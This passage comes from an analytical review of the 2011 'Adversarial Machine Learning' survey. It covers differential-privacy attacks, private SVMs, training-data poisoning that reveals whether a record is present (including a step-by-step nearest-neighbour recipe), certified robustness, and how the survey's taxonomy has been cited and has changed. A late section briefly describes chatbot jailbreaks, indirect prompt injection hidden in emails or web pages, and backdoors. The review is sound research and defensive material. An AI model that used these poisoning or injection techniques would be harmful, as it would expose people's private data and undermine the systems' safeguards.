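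This is too strong, as a small example shows. Suppose the database contains 1,000 bits, the mechanism releases their mean with added noise, and ε is 0.1. Changing one bit changes the mean by 0.001, so the noise has a scale of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. An attacker who knows that 500 of the other 999 bits are ones knows that the true mean is either 0.500 or 0.501, but he learns very little about which it is from one noisy answer.

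Now suppose he averages 100 answers, each with fresh noise. The standard deviation falls to about 0.0014, not much more than the gap between the two candidates. If he chooses the candidate closer to his average, he will be right about 64% of the time, so he has gained real evidence from only a tenth as many queries as there are rows.

A larger database does not make the attack harder. With a million rows, the gap between the candidates and the noise are both a thousand times smaller. The number of answers the attacker needs depends on 1/ε², not on *n*. After 10,000 queries, or 1% of the number of rows, he would identify the missing bit more than 99.9% of the time.

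After describing the attack, Huang and colleagues partly concede the point by saying that the attack fails for "sufficiently small" ε. That is correct, but how small ε must be depends on the number of queries. When each answer has fresh noise, the logarithms in the definition add up, so 100 answers with ε = 0.1 guarantee only ε = 10 overall. One database could then be 22,000 times as likely as its neighbour to produce a given set of answers. Keeping the total at 0.1 this way would require ε = 0.001 for each answer. The noise would then have a scale of 1, making each answer useless as an estimate of a mean that must lie between 0 and 1.

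However, the attacker needs new answers from the mechanism. If a company trains and publishes one private classifier, he can query it a million times without weakening the guarantee, because the mechanism has produced only one answer, the classifier itself. The risk returns if the company regularly retrains on overlapping data, as the owner of a spam filter has to do.

### Private support vector machines

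The survey's main example of private learning comes from *Learning in a Large Function Space* (2009), in which Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues designed private versions of the support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary non-linear SVM stores some of its training examples, so anyone who receives the classifier also receives the records of the people in those examples.

The linear case is simpler because the classifier is just a list of weights, one for each feature. Rubinstein and colleagues proved that changing one of *n* training examples changes the weights by a total of at most

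4*C*κ√*d* / *n*

This formula is for the usual SVM loss, where *d* is the number of features, κ is the maximum length of an example and *C* sets how heavily the SVM penalises training errors. The mechanism trains a normal SVM, then adds Laplace noise to each weight, with a scale equal to this sensitivity divided by ε.

More data therefore means less noise. With 100 features, *C* and κ equal to 1, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the noise scale is 0.04. The noise vector then typically has a length of about 0.57, while the weight vector has a length of at most 1, so the classifier may be badly distorted. With 100,000 examples, the noise is ten times smaller.

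A non-linear SVM compares examples through a kernel, a function that measures similarity, and may implicitly use infinitely many features. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore approximate the kernel with a limited number of randomly chosen sine and cosine features. The mechanism can then add noise to a finite list of weights, as in the linear case, and no longer has to publish any training examples.

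"Adversarial Machine Learning" calls a private classifier useful if its output is very likely to be close to the ordinary SVM's for every input. Usefulness sets an upper limit on the noise and privacy sets a lower one, and the two can conflict. For a linear SVM, any mechanism with ε = 0.1 must, on some databases, fail to stay within √*C*/(2*n*) of the ordinary output at least 47% of the time.

With 10,000 examples and *C* = 1, this impossibility result only rules out matching the ordinary SVM to within 0.00005, a precision few users would need. Huang and colleagues also cite a more worrying result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. An attacker who can ask for the sums of chosen subsets of an *n*-bit database can reconstruct almost all of it if the noise in the answers is much smaller than √*n*.

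### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Huang and colleagues gave no example of an attacker who corrupts training data to make a model reveal someone else's record. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues later demonstrated this attack on several kinds of model in *Truth Serum* (2022).

The survey's simplest example of extracting private data uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a majority vote among the most similar training examples. If the classifier uses five neighbours, an attacker who can add training data can find out with certainty, from a single query, whether a particular patient's record is in the training set. He adds four exact copies of the record, two with the correct label and two with a wrong one, and a fifth, slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. He then queries the record. If the real record is present, the five nearest neighbours are that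 record and the four exact copies, so the correct label wins by three votes to two. If it is absent, the altered copy is the fifth neighbour and the wrong label wins.

Neural networks do not give such a clean signal, but the attacker still tries to make the model's behaviour depend as much as possible on whether the target record is in the training data. Adding mislabeled copies of the record lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, so the real record has a larger effect if it is present. Correctly labeled copies would not work, because the model would then learn the record either way.

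Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They set the attack to mistake only about one in 1,000 images from outside the training set for training images. Without poisoning, it correctly identified 7% of the training images. With eight poisoned examples, or 0.02% of the data, it identified 59%.

They also hid random six-digit numbers in a collection of Wikipedia text and trained small language models on it. An attacker who could choose the text before a secret number, and who added 64 poisoned passages, needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. This shows that the threat is real, but the figures are weak evidence of the risk to a large commercial model because the models were small and the attacker knew a lot about the context of each secret.

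The attack also weakens the protection offered by secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several organisations train a model together without showing one another their data. Huang and colleagues had noted that the finished model could still leak private data. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a participant can increase the leak by contributing bad data while following every step of the protocol. When the attacker supplied half the training set, the error rate for identifying other people's records fell by a factor of eight.

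Differential privacy still works when an attacker has poisoned the database, because its guarantee covers every possible database. Huang and colleagues were right about this in 2011, provided the same condition on ε and the number of answers holds.

Differential privacy still makes language models much less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google likened its abilities to those of non-private models from about five years earlier. The guarantee has an ε of 2 and a tiny allowance for failure, and it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. A person whose details appear in many sequences gets weaker protection.

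### Randomization as a defence against evasion

Noise protects private data, and Huang and colleagues suspected that it might also make a classifier harder to evade, but they knew of few positive results. Battista Biggio and colleagues had found that a spam filter built from several randomised classifiers resisted attacks better, but nobody had proved that such a filter takes more queries to evade.

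*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a later analysis in which the defender's best policy tends to be one of two extremes. Against targeted attacks, the defender should choose among classifiers completely at random, regardless of their accuracy, but against indiscriminate attacks it is usually best not to randomise at all.

The first strong guarantees for large neural networks came from differential privacy. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the rows. They added noise inside the network so that a small change to the pixels could shift each label's average score only by a limited amount. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no change of that size can make another label overtake it.

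Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained a tighter guarantee. Their method classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p*, the result cannot change unless the attacker alters the image by a Euclidean distance of at least

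σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 84%, the distance is about 0.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method correctly classified 49% of test images with a guarantee at that distance. An attacker can use up the whole 0.5 by changing one colour value of one pixel by half its range.

"Adversarial Machine Learning" aimed to make small changes that evade a model take too many queries to find. Such a certificate instead proves that no change below a certain size will evade the model, however many queries the attacker makes. The survey reported that nobody had a proven defence against evasion. A certificate provides one, but only against small changes that the defender can measure in advance. It may not cover a spammer who changes most of the words in a sentence but keeps its meaning, or someone who rephrases a request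 in the same way to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot.

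## How has the survey been cited, and which of its ideas lasted?

Later authors mostly cite the 2011 survey for its definition of the field or its classification of attacks. Citation totals are an unreliable guide to its influence because automatic counts can easily mix up its citations with those of several related works that have almost the same title. Tygar published a magazine article called "Adversarial Machine Learning" in the same year, and four of the survey's five authors later published a book with that title. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also starts the titles of its recent reports on the subject with those words. Catalogues can add to the confusion. The University of Melbourne's record places the survey in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, the larger event that hosted AISec.

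### What authors cite it for

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), defines the field as the design of algorithms that resist attack, the study of attackers' capabilities and the understanding of the consequences of attacks. The 2011 survey was their only source for this definition, and the first two parts closely follow its wording. They based their classification of attacks mainly on five surveys from 2018 and listed the 2011 survey among eight additional sources.

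Ishai Rosenberg and colleagues also cite the survey for its definition of the field, and Nikolaos Pitropakis and colleagues cite it as an early taxonomy. A Virginia Tech course page, *Reading List (new papers will be added...)*, includes the survey alongside the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines.

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Biggio and Roli make more use of the survey's ideas. They base their model of the attacker on the "popular attack taxonomy" of the survey and its 2006 and 2010 predecessors. They usually cite the three papers together, so it is hard to tell what the survey itself contributed. Privacy is an exception, because they treat it as a third kind of violation and only the survey, of the three papers, does the same.

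NIST withdrew its 2019 draft in March 2023 and replaced it with a new report. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still describes the field in terms of attackers' capabilities and algorithms that withstand attack, but it does not cite the survey. It also omits the 2006 and 2010 papers, Tygar's article and the book, though it cites the Berkeley group's experiments on SpamBayes and network monitoring.

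Vassilev and colleagues name Biggio and Roli's work as one of two earlier classifications, so their scheme has a documented but indirect link to the survey. The resemblance between the two schemes would prove little by itself, because confidentiality, integrity and availability are standard categories in computer security, and later authors could have taken them from there.

### Did the field begin with the survey?

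Yee Wei Law (2023), in a University of South Australia glossary, writes that the field "can be traced back to" the survey, but research on the subject began at least seven years earlier. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters. That work, and work by Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, showed that a few careful changes could get a spam message past a linear classifier while leaving it readable. The 2006 Berkeley paper then classified attacks more generally. By the end of 2010, the subject had also had its own workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*.

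Biggio and Roli were arguing against the view that the field began in 2014. That year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that changes too small for people to notice could make deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of learned calculations, misclassify images. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers who took this work as the beginning rediscovered effects that others had already studied in simpler classifiers.

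They had a personal stake, since Biggio was the lead author of the 2012 poisoning paper and of an influential 2013 paper on evasion. But much of their evidence concerns other people's work, and the dates are easy to check. Their case against dating the field's start to 2014 is convincing, and it applies equally to 2011.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, studies learners that receive corrupted training examples, so it is better seen as a precursor to research on poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues instead date the first known evasion attacks to it.

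Law's claim is more plausible when applied to the field's name. Dalvi and colleagues had titled their paper "Adversarial Classification", and Lowd and Meek had used "Adversarial Learning". The survey and Tygar's article, both from 2011, were titled "Adversarial Machine Learning". They probably helped to establish that name, though others may have used the phrase before.

### What happened to "causative" and "exploratory"?

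The distinction between attacking a model's training and attacking the finished model has lasted, though mostly not under the survey's names. Biggio and Roli note that causative attacks are now better known as poisoning, and exploratory attacks as evasion.

"Poisoning" is a natural replacement for "causative", but "evasion" covers only part of what the survey meant by "exploratory". For example, someone who queries a medical model to find out whether a patient's record was in its training data is making an exploratory attack, but not trying to evade the model.

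Authors who kept the word "exploratory" have narrowed its meaning in opposite ways. In the introduction to *SoK* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues use it for attacks that make a trained model produce a chosen output, and call attacks that extract the model itself "oracle" attacks. Later in the paper, they return to the broad meaning and call every attack on a trained model exploratory, including those that only gather information.

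Anirban Chakraborty and colleagues, in one of the 2018 surveys on which NIST's draft relied, instead list evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks as three separate kinds. For them, an exploratory attacker queries a model to learn about its algorithm and training data. A spammer who replaces suspicious words with synonyms would not count as exploratory under this definition, although this was one of the Berkeley group's own examples. The 2011 survey allowed this reading because its list of categories described exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information.

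### How the other categories changed

The table compares the survey's main distinctions with two later schemes.

| | Survey, 2011 | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of attack | Causative or exploratory | Poisoning or evasion | Training or deployment |
| Violation | Integrity, availability or privacy | The same three | The same three, plus misuse for generative AI |
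| Specificity | Targeted to indiscriminate | The same, plus the type of error wanted | No separate category |
| Attacker's knowledge | Algorithm, features and data | These, plus the trained parameters | White-box, gray-box or black-box |

The three violations kept their names, but their definitions broadened. In the survey, an integrity attack produces false negatives, which makes sense only if one class is harmful and the other harmless. An image classifier may have a thousand harmless classes, and if an attacker makes it label a cat as a dog, the mistake is neither a false negative nor a false positive in the survey's sense. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an integrity violation as making a system perform badly and give predictions that suit the attacker.

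The survey's definition of availability includes slow service as well as wrong answers, so it covers energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs that take a model unusually long to process. The Berkeley group had suggested a similar attack on spam filters, using emails with images that would be slow to process.

Privacy now often includes keeping the model itself secret. Papernot and colleagues use the traditional term "confidentiality" and point out that a model's structure and parameters may be valuable intellectual property. Lowd and Meek had reconstructed a classifier to evade it, but a competitor might copy a model to use it.

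Specificity has become the most confusing of the survey's axes. In the survey, a targeted attack concerns one or a few particular inputs. Many later researchers call an attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign so that a car's model classifies it as a speed limit sign. This attack is targeted in both senses, because it concerns one sign and the attacker chose the label. If the attacker would accept any wrong label, the attack is targeted only in the survey's sense.

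Biggio and Roli saw this problem and gave the choice of label its own name, "error specificity". An error is "specific" if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and "generic" if any wrong label will do. Not everyone has adopted these terms. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, use "targeted" in the newer sense for evasion and in the survey's sense for poisoning.

The survey had discussed the attacker's knowledge separately from its three axes. Biggio and Roli turned it into a formal part of their model, with four components:

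θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*)

Here *D* is the training data, *X* the set of features, *f* the learning algorithm and *w* the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A typical gray-box attacker knows *X* and *f* but has to replace *D* with similar data and use it to estimate *w*. A spammer could do this by collecting ordinary email, training a substitute filter on it and testing spam against that filter.

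A black-box attacker has only approximations of all four, but Biggio and Roli argue that such an attacker still knows something. Someone attacking an image classifier, for example, at least knows that its inputs are pixels and what it is supposed to recognise. Their point is close to the survey's argument that designers should not rely on keeping their features secret.

### What generative AI added

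Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text or images instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Vassilev and colleagues keep the three violations for these systems and add a fourth, misuse, in which someone gets around restrictions the developer built in to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot may refuse a request containing a forbidden word but answer if the user draws the word out of keyboard characters.

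In the survey's terms, this is close to an exploratory integrity attack, because the user has disguised a harmful input as a harmless one. But while a spam filter that makes this mistake lets through a message the spammer had already written, a chatbot may give the attacker information he did not have.

Indirect prompt injection is harder to fit into the survey's scheme. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a chatbot will read while working for someone else. This attack is exploratory because the attacker does not touch the training data. But the survey scores its game by comparing each prediction with a true label, and a request to summarise someone's email has no single true label. A privacy violation may also involve the user's current documents rather than the training data.

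Vassilev and colleagues also give supply chain attacks their own category. Many organisations build on models that someone else has trained, and a malicious supplier can change the parameters directly. The survey's causative category does not clearly cover such changes, because it requires the attacker to influence the training data.

Backdoors fit the survey's scheme fairly well. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. The survey's game already allowed a causative attacker to control both. Nelson's pseudospam attack came close to a backdoor, with email headers as the trigger.

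### How good is it as a survey?

The survey is narrow as a review of the literature. Both case studies and the main example of private learning are the authors' own work, and much of the theory of evasion comes from their group. They cite 65 works and describe other people's attacks, but give their own research far more space.

This is easier to defend in a paper that grew out of a talk about a single project. In the abstract, Huang and colleagues promise a taxonomy, models of the attacker and a discussion of vulnerabilities, but do not claim to cover the whole field. By contrast, Barreno and colleagues set out in 2010 to "survey and analyze the literature" of attacks. Their article is better for readers who want to know what others had done by then.

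The survey does not cover deep neural networks either. This is understandable, since the best-known attacks on them came two or three years later, but most of the research is now about these networks. The literature has also become too large for any one survey. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024, and say that they did not try to cover them all.

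### The book

Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar developed the material into a textbook, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Many references date it to 2018, but the book's copyright page gives 2019. Ling Huang, the survey's first author, appears only in the acknowledgments.

Joseph and colleagues organise most of the book around the survey's first axis. After an introductory part, one part covers causative attacks and another covers exploratory attacks. The exploratory part has a chapter on privacy and one on evasion, so they keep the broad meaning of "exploratory" that others were abandoning. They also bring back separate games for the two kinds of attack, which the survey had merged into one.

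The part on causative attacks begins with the sphere-shaped detector of 2006. It also analyzes detectors that replace old points with new ones, and compares rules for choosing which point to drop. The next two chapters cover SpamBayes, including the pseudospam attack that the survey left out, and the network monitor.

The authors add real cases to the privacy chapter, such as the release of AOL users' search records, and a second method of training private support vector machines. They extend the theory of evasion to more ways of measuring the attacker's cost and give full proofs in the appendices.

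The book covers similar topics to the survey in much more depth. Its three detailed studies of poisoning all continue the Berkeley group's work. Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, in an endorsement printed at the front, praises its analysis of "recently discovered surprising weaknesses in deep learning systems", though none of its chapter or section titles mentions deep learning.
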